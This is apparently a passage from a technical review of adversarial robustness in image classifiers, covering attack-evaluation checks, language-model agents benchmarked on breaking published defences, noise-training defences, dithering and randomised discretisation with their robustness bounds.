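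More steps or a larger budget should never raise robust accuracy. If they do, the attack is faulty. If doubling the steps lowers robust accuracy, the original attack had not converged. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks at 8/255 usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though some cases have needed a million. It makes sense to test the number of EOT draws by doubling it too. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so accuracy must fall to chance.

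Attackers with less information should also do no better than those with more. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training failed this check in its designers' own results, where the model had 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but 67% under a transfer attack. The check is less informative for randomised classifiers when the weaker attack is a query attack because, as Carlini and colleagues note, randomness also defeats many attacks that use no gradients, so both attacks can fail.

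Robust accuracy should not exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image alone. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) found that an attack on a published defence pushed each image away from the label the classifier had predicted instead of the correct label. The attack sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes, which can raise robust accuracy above clean accuracy. With a randomised classifier, a small excess can also be due to chance.

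Errors can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Suppose a randomised classifier mislabels an image in 5% of draws. An attack that checks the label after each of 100 steps and stops at the first error would appear to succeed 99.4% of the time, even if its perturbation did nothing. A fair test classifies the finished image again with fresh draws. Athalye and colleagues used a stricter test for some randomised defences, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Zhang and colleagues corrected their first report because a bug had allowed perturbations ten times the permitted size. They now recommend saving the finished images and checking them with a separate program.

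### Planting an adversarial example

The usual checks look for symptoms of a weak attack. Zimmermann and colleagues devised a test that gives the attack a problem with a known solution. For each test image, the evaluator:

1. samples many slightly altered copies well inside the perturbation budget and one or more at its edge;
2. passes them all through the defended network, keeping every layer except the last;
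3. trains a new last layer to label the inner copies 0 and the edge copies 1, and skips the image if it cannot separate them perfectly;
4. runs the original attack on this new two-class network, starting from the unaltered image.

The copies at the edge are adversarial examples by construction, so a sound attack should find one. Zimmermann and colleagues passed an attack if it did so for 95% of images. They also tried random guessing, with about as many guesses as the attack had steps, because passing the test means little if guessing would pass too.

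They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 failed. In one failed test, the attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of images. The code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the number of attack steps from 20 to 75 raised the test score from 4% to 100% and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

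The test is most useful as a reason to distrust a reported figure. Zhang and colleagues used it this way when they found that the original evaluation of their target scored only 60%. Passing the test does not establish that an attack is strong enough. The attack that aimed at the wrong label passed because every image in the two-class problem starts with a correct label. An attack that fails the test can still be useful, since four improved attacks broke their targets but scored below the pass mark.

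### AI agents that write attacks

Designing an adaptive attack used to take an expert's time, much of it spent on software. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them. AI agents can now do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on language models could break published image defences without human help. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of defences in researchers' original code and 87% of defences rewritten as teaching exercises. The best single model named in the paper, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% and 79% respectively.

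The March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* covers 51 implementations of real defences and 24 exercises. An agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half its clean value. Some of the defences use adversarial training, and these typically keep more than half their clean accuracy under the best known attacks, so even a perfect attacker would score below 100%.

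Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in that version, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients from 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 and PGD on 11. Randomness caused some of the early failures, because the agent rejected correct code whose outputs did not exactly match the reference. Rounding and similar operations caused many of the later failures. In one case the agent invented a stand-in gradient that returned the sum of the pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. When PGD failed because of masked gradients, the agent never found the correct fix. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

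The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At the lowest price, with about one success in eight on real code, each broken defence cost roughly $4. Anyone who proposes a new defence can therefore afford an automated attempt, although a failed attempt is little evidence that the defence works, because the agents often had trouble with software. Newer models should do better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have since devised attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods, and argues that every new defence should face automated attack research as a minimum test.

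## How much robustness does noise training give when it is measured?

The theory predicts that noise training protects against changes of one or two grey levels but adds little protection against changes of eight (8/255). Few experiments test this directly, because most also add noise when the classifier is in use or combine noise training with adversarial training.

### Gaussian augmentation

In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) proposed Gaussian data augmentation as a less computationally demanding alternative to adversarial training. The method trains the network on ten noisy copies of each image and adds no noise when the network is used. They argued that adversarial training protects only along the few directions that its attack finds, whereas noise covers many directions and teaches the network to lose confidence gradually as an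 image moves away from a training example. They used σ = 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and σ = 0.05 (about 13 grey levels) for CIFAR-10.

In a white-box test that appears to use the digits, an FGSM perturbation was enlarged in small steps until the label changed. Accuracy was 52.07% for an undefended network, 56.44% with adversarial training and 73.96% with Gaussian augmentation. The average perturbation needed to change a label grew from 20% to 44% of the image's L2 length. On MNIST, noise also cut the average loss gradient from 0.0609 to 0.0244, as expected from Bishop's penalty on sensitivity.

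The test was easy. The adversarial training in the comparison used one-step FGSM examples, which made it a weak baseline. The white-box attacks were also all forms of FGSM, so the measured lengths are upper limits.

CIFAR-10 was harder to defend than digits. For the linear classifier with equal weights, resisting a perturbation of 8/255 requires a boundary 1.74 away, which is 35 standard deviations when σ = 0.05. Training with noise that small does almost nothing to push the boundary that far. Zantedeschi and colleagues reported that small perturbations easily defeated several defences that had worked on digits, although their own defence still did better than the others. The CIFAR-10 figures in their tables are for transfer attacks.

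### Letting the network choose the noise

He, Rakin and Fan (2019), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training set the strength of the noise in each layer. Their method, PNI, replaces each weight v in a layer with

ṽ = v + α·η, where η is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s

Here s is the standard deviation of the layer's own weights, and α is a single number that the layer learns. The training program adjusts α by gradient descent like any other parameter, using

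∂L/∂α = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∂L/∂ṽᵢ

The network draws new noise for every image, during both training and use. Other versions add the noise to the input or to the values passed between layers.

With ordinary training, gradient descent shrinks the noise in parametric noise injection (PNI) almost to zero, because the noise makes the training images harder to fit. In a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, the learned noise scale α started at 0.25 in every layer and ended between 0.001 and 0.009. The network was 92.11% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% accurate under a seven-step PGD attack at 8/255. PNI therefore needs adversarial training to work at all. The result does not test fixed noise, since hardly any noise was left.

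He and colleagues therefore trained on a loss that gave equal weight to clean and attacked images. The first five layers kept some noise, with α between 0.049 and 0.771, while α stayed at 0.033 or below in the others. The noise also had to be on while the training program generated its attacks. When it was off during that step, robust accuracy reached only 18.11%.

They then tested the finished networks with the noise on and with it off, which separates the effect on the weights from the effect of randomness in use. These are the robust accuracies under seven-step PGD at 8/255:

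| Network | Plain adversarial training | PNI, noise off in use | PNI, noise on in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1% | 31.6% | 45.9% |
| ResNet-32 | 42.1% | 35.3% | 43.5% |
| ResNet-44 | 40.8% | 39.6% | 48.5% |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1% | 41.6% | 46.3% |
| ResNet-20, 1.5 times as wide | 42.0% | 38.4% | 46.7% |
| ResNet-20, twice as wide | 43.1% | 39.1% | 46.1% |
| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 46.1% | 43.8% | 49.1% |

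With the noise turned off, six of the seven networks trained with PNI were less robust than the same networks given plain adversarial training, so PNI's whole advantage in those six came from the noise at test time. In the seventh, ResNet-56, the weights account for 1.5 of the 6.2 points gained. Some of the shortfall with the noise off may have arisen because clean images counted for half of the training loss and because the weights had adapted to noise that was no longer there.

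He and colleagues denied that the noise was merely confusing the attack. On a ResNet-18, a much larger network, accuracy stopped falling after about 40 PGD steps, and at 100 steps PNI was still more accurate than plain adversarial training. This is some evidence for their view, but they did not report an attack that used EOT.

Other measurements of PNI were mixed. The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes a label. On the widest ResNet-20, the average L2 length of the perturbations it found was 1.97 against plain adversarial training and 1.95 against PNI. On the ResNet-18, the averages were 2.39 and 2.62. A query attack that estimates gradients from class scores succeeded on nearly 80% of 200 images against plain adversarial training and on 58% against PNI, but noise in the scores also makes those estimates less accurate, which may account for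 part of the difference.

### Noise in training against noise added afterwards

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared many such designs. They first tested disturbances applied only after training, against attackers who did not know about the defence. The attacks reduced the accuracy of undefended networks to 0%. Disturbing the attacked images before classification restored it to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. Gaussian noise, uniform noise, coarser colours and two kinds of compression gave similar results when they changed the image by a similar amount.

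This recovery depends on the attack stopping just past the decision boundary, where a small random change can easily carry the image back. Attacks that seek the smallest perturbation stop there. Dziedzic and Krishnan found a sign of this in the loss gradients for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The class that the network chose had the smallest gradient on 99% of clean images but on only 1% of adversarial images. An attacker can avoid the problem by pushing the image farther past the boundary, and in Dziedzic and Krishnan's experiments the stronger perturbations were still imperceptible.

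The attacker doesn't need to know what kind of noise the defender uses. Dziedzic and Krishnan built an attack that assumed Laplace noise, which resembles Gaussian noise but produces large values more often, and limited it to one adaptive step. Clean accuracy was above 91% for each of the three noise defences they tested. Under the attack, accuracy fell to 46.7% for Laplace noise, 39.2% for uniform noise and 23.8% for Gaussian noise. With unlimited adaptive steps, it fell to 0%.

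Networks trained with the noise did better. The main example was RobustNet, an earlier design that adds noise before every convolutional layer in both training and use, with σ = 0.2 before the first layer and 0.1 before the others. EOT with ten draws reduced its accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and further draws lowered it little more. A compression defence applied only in use kept up to 50% accuracy under an oblivious attack with an L2 distortion of 0.4, but no accuracy under an adaptive one. Dziedzic and Krishnan concluded that perturbation defences offer almost no robustness to adaptive attacks unless the network has also seen the perturbations in training.

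That conclusion comes from comparing noise in both training and use with noise in use alone, so it does not show the effect of noise in training alone. Training with noise does let the network tolerate more noise in use. Uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel value cut the clean accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 93.56% to 70.67%. In a related design that adds noise to the weights, σ = 0.01 in use did no harm and gave no robustness, while σ = 0.02 reduced accuracy to chance. After training with noise, the network could work with σ = 0.07, which made it more robust but lowered its clean accuracy somewhat.

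RobustNet's remaining accuracy may not reflect real robustness. Dziedzic and Krishnan themselves judged that the design masks its gradients by randomising them. The Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, also failed against RobustNet, and only about 20% of the misclassified images the attack found as starting points were still misclassified when the network classified them again.

Other tests combined noise with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, using EOT and up to 1,000 PGD steps. Plain adversarial training was more robust than RobustNet under PGD but less robust under C&W. RobustNet with adversarial training was more robust than plain adversarial training under both. PNI was roughly level with plain adversarial training under C&W for most perturbation sizes, so its advantage under seven-step PGD did not carry over.

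### Correlated noise

In all these designs, the noise in one weight or pixel is independent of the noise in the next. Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, extended PNI by letting the noise values in a layer vary together. The covariance matrix of their noise is

Σ = Λ + VVᵀ

where Λ is diagonal and describes independent noise, and V is a matrix with five columns, each a pattern along which many weights shift at once. The network learns both during adversarial training.

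On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20 and seven-step PGD, correlated noise gave 48.84% robust accuracy, against 46.11% for PNI in the same experiments. Clean accuracy fell from 82.84% to 78.48%, a loss larger than the gain in robust accuracy. When Zheltonozhskii and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps, robust accuracy levelled off at about 33%. They took this as a sign of true robustness, but it also means the seven-step attack had overstated robust accuracy by about 16 points. They gave no matching figure for plain adversarial training, so it is unclear how much of the advantage remains with more steps.

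Better adversarial training can produce a similar gain without noise. On a larger network under a ten-step PGD attack, the reported accuracy was 38.58% for plain adversarial training, 53.34% for PNI and 55.76% for correlated noise. MMA, a form of adversarial training that adds no noise and is designed to increase each image's distance from the decision boundary, reached 54.86% on the same network design.

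Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, took the shape of the noise from the attacks themselves. Their interest was partly in the brain, where responses to the same picture vary from one showing to the next. They worked with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes, and a network modelled on LeNet, an early convolutional design, with three convolutional and three fully connected layers. The method has four steps:

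1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Attack the training images and record how much each attack changes the values inside a chosen layer, usually the second.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of these changes, and scale it so that the average variance per value is fixed.
4. Freeze the network up to that layer, and retrain the rest on clean images while adding Gaussian noise with this covariance.

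The noise stays on after training. It is strongest along the directions in which attacks push the layer's values, so the later layers learn to ignore movement in those directions. For comparison, Preble and colleagues tried uncorrelated noise with the same variances, and unstructured noise with equal variance everywhere.

The attack was AutoPGD, the version of PGD that AutoAttack uses, and the paper gives two sets of results that disagree. In the text, accuracy at ε = 0.166, or about 42 grey levels, is 0.55 with fully correlated noise, 0.34 with uncorrelated noise of varying strength, 0.24 with unstructured noise and 0.00 with no noise. In the table, the figures at ε = 0.16 are 0.33, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.00, although a smaller attack budget should not lower accuracy. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.54 for correlated noise at ε = 0.10 and 0.25 at ε = 0.18, which fits the table, so the higher figures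 in the text are probably for a budget of about 0.10. Correlated noise gives the highest accuracy in both sets.

The paper does not describe averaging the attack over draws of the noise (EOT), so even the lower accuracy figures are upper limits. There is some evidence that the gradients were still useful, because AutoPGD reduced accuracy more than Square Attack, which uses no gradients and left accuracy at 0.75 for the same budget. But this comparison does not show how much further EOT would have reduced the 0.33.

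The advantage of correlations also depended on which layer received the noise. With noise in the first layer and ε = 0.10, uncorrelated noise of varying strength gave an accuracy of 0.56, unstructured noise 0.50 and correlated noise 0.49. The simpler, uncorrelated noise in the first layer therefore did about as well as correlated noise in the second. The correlations also did not have to come from attacks. When Preble and colleagues computed them from images with random Gaussian noise, accuracy under AutoPGD was 0.69 at ε = 0.04 and 0.33 at ε = 0.18, compared with 0.72 and 0.25 when they computed them from attacks.

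Adversarial training did better than all of these noise methods. Under PGD at ε = 0.1, it scored 0.74, compared with 0.57 for correlated noise. Preble and colleagues call their method a proof of concept and note that stronger noise lowered accuracy on clean images.

In an appendix, Preble and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a small vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. It was over 98% accurate on clean images, and PGD reduced this to a few per cent. They added noise after the first block of layers and tested budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. Correlated noise did significantly better than the alternatives at the best noise strength for each budget, and the best variance was four times as large for the larger budget. The results appear only as a chart. Each setting had four training runs, and with so few, a two-sided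 version of their test reaches significance only if every run in one group beats every run in the other. They did not compare the method with adversarial training and, again, did not mention averaging over the noise.

### Gains on random corruption

Noise training has a much better record against accidental image corruption than against adversarial attacks. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the training images corrupted, and repeated each setting ten times. They corrupted the images with Gaussian noise, blur, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

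A network trained only on clean images was about 25% accurate when salt-and-pepper noise affected a fifth of the pixels. Corrupting 10 to 20% of the training images raised this to about 91%, while accuracy on clean images stayed between 91% and 92%. For the strongest blur, accuracy rose from about 20% to over 80%. Corrupting just 10% of the training images gave most of the benefit. These tests used the same type and strength of corruption as the training, and none involved an adversarial attack.

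The gains can extend to corruptions the network has never seen. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) trained with Gaussian noise and with speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter pixels. With careful tuning, this training matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies corruptions such as snow and blur to ImageNet photographs. They improved on that result by training against the most harmful noise distribution they could find. They still drew the noise for each pixel independently, so the network faced a weaker adversary than an attacker who chooses every pixel value.

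Noise training does not help with every corruption. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained networks became worse at handling low contrast. In Preble and colleagues' experiments, correlated noise shaped by motion blur raised accuracy on blurred clothing pictures from 0.30 to 0.64, whereas unstructured noise left it at 0.29. Noise shaped by one corruption usually gave little or no protection against a different one, but noise shaped by one adversarial attack worked about as well against other attacks.

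Training with noise can make a model much more robust to corrupted images but barely more robust to adversarial ones, because random noise moves an image only slightly towards the decision boundary.

### The adversarial-training yardstick

At least one result appears to contradict this. Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, reported that noise training nearly matched adversarial training on ImageNet. They compressed the training images with a modified form of JPEG, added Gaussian noise, and fine-tuned an existing network on a loss that gave these images a weight of 0.1 and clean images 0.9. They compared the result with two fast versions of adversarial training, under PGD with ten restarts:

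| Method | Clean accuracy (trained for 2/255) | Robust at 2/255 | Clean accuracy (trained for 4/255) | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" adversarial training | 60.90% | 43.43% | 55.45% | 30.18% |
| "Free" adversarial training | 64.37% | 43.28% | 60.42% | 31.08% |
| Compression and noise, 28 passes | 63.10% | 42.17% | 63.01% | 30.85% |

If these figures held up, a small amount of random noise would give nearly as much robustness as adversarial training, which neither the theory nor the PNI experiments would lead us to expect. The figures are open to doubt because Zhang and Gao did not run AutoAttack and do not state whether compression stayed on during this test. If it did, its rounding step would have masked the gradients.

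Their full defence combines five networks trained at different levels of compression, and it kept 60% accuracy under a BPDA attack. They argued that no single smooth function could approximate all five compression steps, but an attacker could approximate each step with its own smooth function and add up the gradients. The full defence scored 68.0% under one oblivious attack, higher than its 66.5% on clean images, so at least the oblivious tests were too weak to measure robustness.

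The best adversarially trained models are now far ahead of all these results. Bunzel compiled the RobustBench standings in July 2026, when the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The leader in each category uses MeanSparse, a step applied after adversarial training that suppresses small variations in the network's internal values:

| Benchmark and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
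|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The average across all 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 was 53.44%. The highest figure that He and colleagues reported for PNI at that budget was 49.1%, with adversarial training and against a much weaker attack.

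Much of the gap to the top models comes from network size. The top CIFAR-10 model has 94 layers and is very wide, while ResNet-20 has only about 270,000 parameters. In He and colleagues' experiments, making ResNet-20 four times as wide raised the score of plain adversarial training from 39.1% to 46.1%, about as much as adding noise to the original network, which raised it to 45.9%. The wider network gives the same answer every time, so its score does not depend on whether the attacker averaged over noise.

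## How does dithering change an image and a perturbation hidden in it?

Defenders dither images in the hope that rounding will erase a perturbation much smaller than the gap between brightness levels. Success depends on how the dithering method chooses each pixel's level.

### Plain rounding

With K evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are Δ = 1/(K − 1) apart. Plain rounding moves each pixel value x to the nearest level:

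Q(x) = Δ · ⌊x/Δ + ½⌋

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With two levels, every value of 0.5 or more becomes white and every other value becomes black. An area of value 0.36 therefore turns solid black.

Rounding removes a small perturbation from most pixels and concentrates it in a few. The change to a pixel disappears unless it pushes the value across a threshold, in which case it grows to the full gap between levels. With two levels, 0 and 1, raising every value by 8/255 flips only the values that started just below 0.5. These make up about 3% of evenly spread values, but each jumps from 0 to 1, so the average brightness still rises by 8/255.

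The result is different when few pixels lie near a threshold. Most pixels in the MNIST digits are almost pure black or white, and Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) found in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker could flip only about 47 of the 784 pixels in the median digit. For a budget of 0.1, they could often list every rounded image that an attacker could produce and run the classifier on all of them. The classifier labelled every version correctly for 96.43% of test digits, which proves that no attack within that budget can succeed on them.

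CIFAR-10 photographs have no such clusters of pixel values. Even with a palette of 300 colours chosen to suit the data, an attacker could turn the median image into about 300²⁷⁶ different rounded versions. Chen and colleagues also tested plain rounding on CIFAR-10 with a BPDA attack and an L∞ budget of 2/255, first on a network trained on ordinary images and then on networks retrained on rounded ones:

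| Levels (K) | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, retrained | Robust, ordinary training | Robust, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.30% | 80.38% | 18.05% | 46.44% |
| 8 | 83.66% | 92.27% | 9.12% | 28.13% |
| 16 | 92.71% | 94.22% | 6.72% | 13.84% |
| 32 | 94.40% | 94.81% | 4.51% | 6.10% |
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.01% | – | 4.20% | – |

Retraining helped most when images were rounded to two levels. At that setting, a perturbation of two grey levels can flip only about 1.6% of evenly spread pixel values from one level to the other. The benefit nearly vanished when the starting network was already adversarially trained and the perturbation budget was raised to 8/255. Robust accuracy was then 45.50% without rounding, about 47% with 8 to 32 levels, and 34.30% with two.

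### Random dither

Random dither compares each pixel value with a random threshold instead of a fixed one. Adding noise u before plain rounding has the same effect. If u is uniform between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, the output equals the input on average with any number of levels, as it did with two:

𝔼[Q(x + u)] = x

To see why, write x = (m + r)Δ, where m is a whole number and r is the fraction of the way from one level to the next. Rounding gives the upper level when u/Δ is at least ½ − r. Since u/Δ is uniform between −½ and ½, this happens with probability r. The average output is therefore

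(1 − r)·mΔ + r·(m + 1)Δ = (m + r)Δ = x

This holds for every value from 0 to 1. Wider noise could push values so far past black or white that clipping would change the average, making dark areas too bright and bright areas too dark.

When dithering reduces an image to two levels, each pixel in an area of value 0.36 becomes white with probability 0.36. If an attacker raises the area's value by 8/255, the probability becomes 0.391. The perturbation survives as this change in probability, which is almost impossible to detect from a single pixel but can be detected from the share of white pixels in a large area.

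Engineers use dither because it preserves detail finer than the rounding step. Xu and Jacques (2018), in *Quantized Compressive Sensing with RIP Matrices*, applied it to compressive sensing, which reconstructs a signal from a limited number of measurements. They proved the averaging rule and showed that rounding errors largely cancel in a weighted sum of many dithered values. More measurements therefore give a better reconstruction, even if each one is coarsely rounded. A classifier also computes weighted sums, so the same cancellation helps it recover both the picture and any perturbation in it.

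The errors do not cancel completely. For one pixel, the error has variance r(1 − r)Δ², which is greatest halfway between two levels. *Estimation from Quantized Gaussian Measurements* (2018) explains that if a system records the noise and subtracts it after rounding, the remaining error is uniform and independent of the input. Its variance is Δ²/12, a third of the halfway value. After subtraction, the pixel values no longer lie on the K levels, so the classifier would not receive a dithered image in the usual sense. Random thresholds can also support a formal robustness guarantee. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) derives one for attacks limited by the sum of the absolute changes.

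### Ordered dither

Ordered dither uses a fixed grid of thresholds, repeated across the image. A two-by-two grid might contain 1/8, 5/8, 7/8 and 3/8. In an area of value 0.36, only the pixel with threshold 1/8 turns white, so the average output is 0.25. Raising the value by 8/255 takes it past 3/8, which turns a second pixel white and doubles the average to 0.5. The same increase from 0.30 would leave the output unchanged.

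Larger grids have more closely spaced thresholds. An eight-by-eight grid has 64 thresholds about four grey levels apart, so a rise of eight grey levels flips two or three pixels in every block of uniform colour. The grid never changes, so an attacker who knows it can work out which pixels will flip without averaging over random draws.

### Floyd–Steinberg error diffusion

Error diffusion uses no noise. It works through the pixels from left to right and top to bottom, and passes each rounding error to neighbours that it has not yet processed. Robert Floyd and Louis Steinberg published the best-known version in 1976. For two levels, the program treats each pixel as follows:

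1. Add any errors passed on by earlier pixels to the original value I, giving Î.
2. Set the output Q to 1 if Î is above 0.5, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Compute the error e = Î − Q.
4. Pass 7/16 of e to the pixel on the right, 3/16 to the one below left, 5/16 to the one below, and 1/16 to the one below right.

Colour images go through this process once for each colour channel. Belousov and colleagues extended it to K levels by changing step 2 to round to the nearest level.

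Suppose the first three pixels in the top row all have the value 0.36, and an attacker lowers the second by 8/255, or 0.0314:

| Pixel | Original image | Second pixel lowered |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3600 → 0 | 0.3600 → 0 |
| Second | 0.3600 + 0.1575 = 0.5175 → 1 | 0.3286 + 0.1575 = 0.4861 → 0 |
| Third | 0.3600 − 0.2111 = 0.1489 → 0 | 0.3600 + 0.2127 = 0.5727 → 1 |

A change of eight grey levels turns the second pixel from white to black and the third from black to white, and later pixels may flip too. Lo and Patel expected this sensitivity to make BPDA's gradients inaccurate.

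The total brightness changes much less than the pattern of dots. The second pixel passes on an error of −0.4825 in the original image and +0.4861 in the altered one. Its output falls by 1, but its neighbours receive 0.9686 more, so the net change is −0.0314, the same as the attacker's change. The four shares of each error add up to 1, so brightness is lost or gained only at the edges of the image. Within any patch, the total output equals the total input apart from errors that cross the patch's boundary. These errors have mixed signs and tend to cancel, so error diffusion usually reproduces the average brightness of a large patch more accurately than random dither does.

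Clean accuracy shows how much of the picture survives. Belousov and colleagues put each transformation in front of DINOv2, one of their large vision networks, and classified photographs from the Pascal VOC collection. It was 94.89% accurate without any transformation:

| Levels (K) | Plain rounding | Rounding, then blur | Floyd–Steinberg | Floyd–Steinberg, then blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.86% | 63.96% | 27.52% | 89.25% |
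| 3 | 85.85% | 76.41% | 91.74% | 90.83% |

With two levels, the unfamiliar dots produced by dithering lowered the network's accuracy more than plain rounding did. Blurring the dots recovered the average brightness of small areas and most of the accuracy. Blurring did little for plainly rounded images, because rounding had already destroyed those averages. A network can also learn to classify dithered images without blurring. In Lo and Patel's experiments on CIFAR-10, networks trained on two-level images reached 88.57% clean accuracy with Floyd–Steinberg dithering and 78.87% with plain rounding.

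Belousov and colleagues argue that error diffusion spreads the perturbation across the image in a form that blurring can remove. This is plausible for perturbations that vary from pixel to pixel, but one that raises a whole patch by the same amount changes the patch's average brightness, which both error diffusion and blurring preserve. The result also depends on the number of output levels, K. With K = 20, adjacent levels are only about 13 grey values apart, and the perturbations in their tests survived almost intact.

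### Does the dither noise hide the attack?

The linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights, used earlier to compare random noise with an attack, can also be used to compare a perturbation with the noise from random dither. Suppose the image is uniformly mid-grey and the dither has two levels. Each output value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25. The squared weights add up to 1, so the classifier's score also has a variance of 0.25, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5.

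An attacker who moves every pixel value by 8/255 can shift this classifier's score by about 1.74. Random dithering alone does not hide the attack. It preserves averages, so the average score still shifts by the same amount, about 3.5 standard deviations of the dither noise. If the clean image's score is 0.87 from the decision boundary, half the size of the shift, dithering flips the label in about 4% of draws without the attack, and the label is wrong in about 96% with it.

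The noise is large enough to hide smaller attacks, because a change of one grey level shifts the score by only 0.4 standard deviations. But it would also mislabel a clean image 0.25 from the boundary in about 31% of draws.

For equal weights and mid-grey pixels, the ratio of shift to noise is 2ε√d, where d is the number of pixel values, so it grows with the size of the image. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the ratio is about 12 at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. More levels also raise the ratio because they reduce the noise. Gaussian weights lower it slightly, to 2.8 for the CIFAR-10 example.

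Floyd–Steinberg dithering would hide this attack even less. The score depends only on total brightness, which the dithering changes only through errors lost at the image's edges. If those errors were independent and evenly spread, they would give the score a standard deviation of about 0.04.

A typical filter in a deep network's first layer takes a weighted sum of only 27 values (three by three pixels in three colours), not the whole image. If the weights are equal, the attack shifts the filter's output by only about a third of a standard deviation. The network then applies nonlinear functions to these noisy outputs before combining them, so the linear example does not show how well a network trained on dithered images will resist attack.

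### Randomised discretisation

Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, built a defence from noise and rounding and derived a guarantee for it. Their method, RandDisc, rounds whole colours to a small palette taken from the image itself:

1. Sample 100 pixels from the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to their colours.
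2. Choose a few of these noisy colours as the palette, favouring colours that are far apart.
3. Add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, then replace the pixel with the nearest palette colour.
4. Give the result to an existing classifier, with no retraining.

Pixels close to a palette colour usually keep that colour despite a small perturbation. Pixels about halfway between two colours receive one or the other at random, and a perturbation changes the probabilities only slightly.

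The guarantee uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how easily samples from two distributions can be told apart. It is the average of log(p/p′) over draws from p, and is zero when p and p′ are the same. Here p is the distribution of transformed versions of the clean image, and p′ is the distribution for the attacked image. If the defence only adds Gaussian noise to n pixels with q colour values each, then

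KL ≤ nqε²/(2σ²)

Applying the same rounding to both noisy images cannot make them easier to tell apart. For RandDisc, Zhang and Liang obtained the bound

KL ≤ sqε²/(2τ²) + Σᵢ maxₐ 𝔼꜀[ KL( r(xᵢ|c) ‖ r(xᵢ + a|c) ) ]

where s is the number of sampled pixels, c is the palette, r(xᵢ|c) is the distribution of the colour that pixel i receives, and a is any permitted change to that pixel. The first term covers the attacker's influence on the palette, and the sum covers the rounding of the pixels.

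Let M be the probability of the correct label on the transformed clean image minus the probability of the likeliest wrong label. An attack can reduce M by at most √(2·KL). The correct label therefore remains the most likely one if

KL < M²/2

The defender can find this label by classifying many independently transformed copies and taking the most frequent answer. (Zhang and Liang printed the condition with its sign reversed, and Dong and Mao (2023), in *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization*, give it correctly.)

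The argument applies to every attack within the L∞ budget and to any classifier. It assumes that the attacker cannot predict the noise and that the defender can estimate M and the bound accurately. To find the worst change to each pixel, Zhang and Liang checked only the eight combinations in which every colour value moves by the full ε. This shortcut relies on ε being small.

M cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee fails once the bound reaches ½. The one-bit dither example has a KL divergence of about 6, far above this limit. The guarantee is even harder to obtain for large photographs, because the bound adds up contributions from every pixel. The Gaussian bound is about 131 for a 299-by-299 colour photograph with noise of 32 grey levels and a change of one grey level. RandDisc's bound was about a third of the Gaussian one on ImageNet, and its guarantee was useful only for changes below a tenth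 of a grey level, which are too small for an ordinary image file to store.

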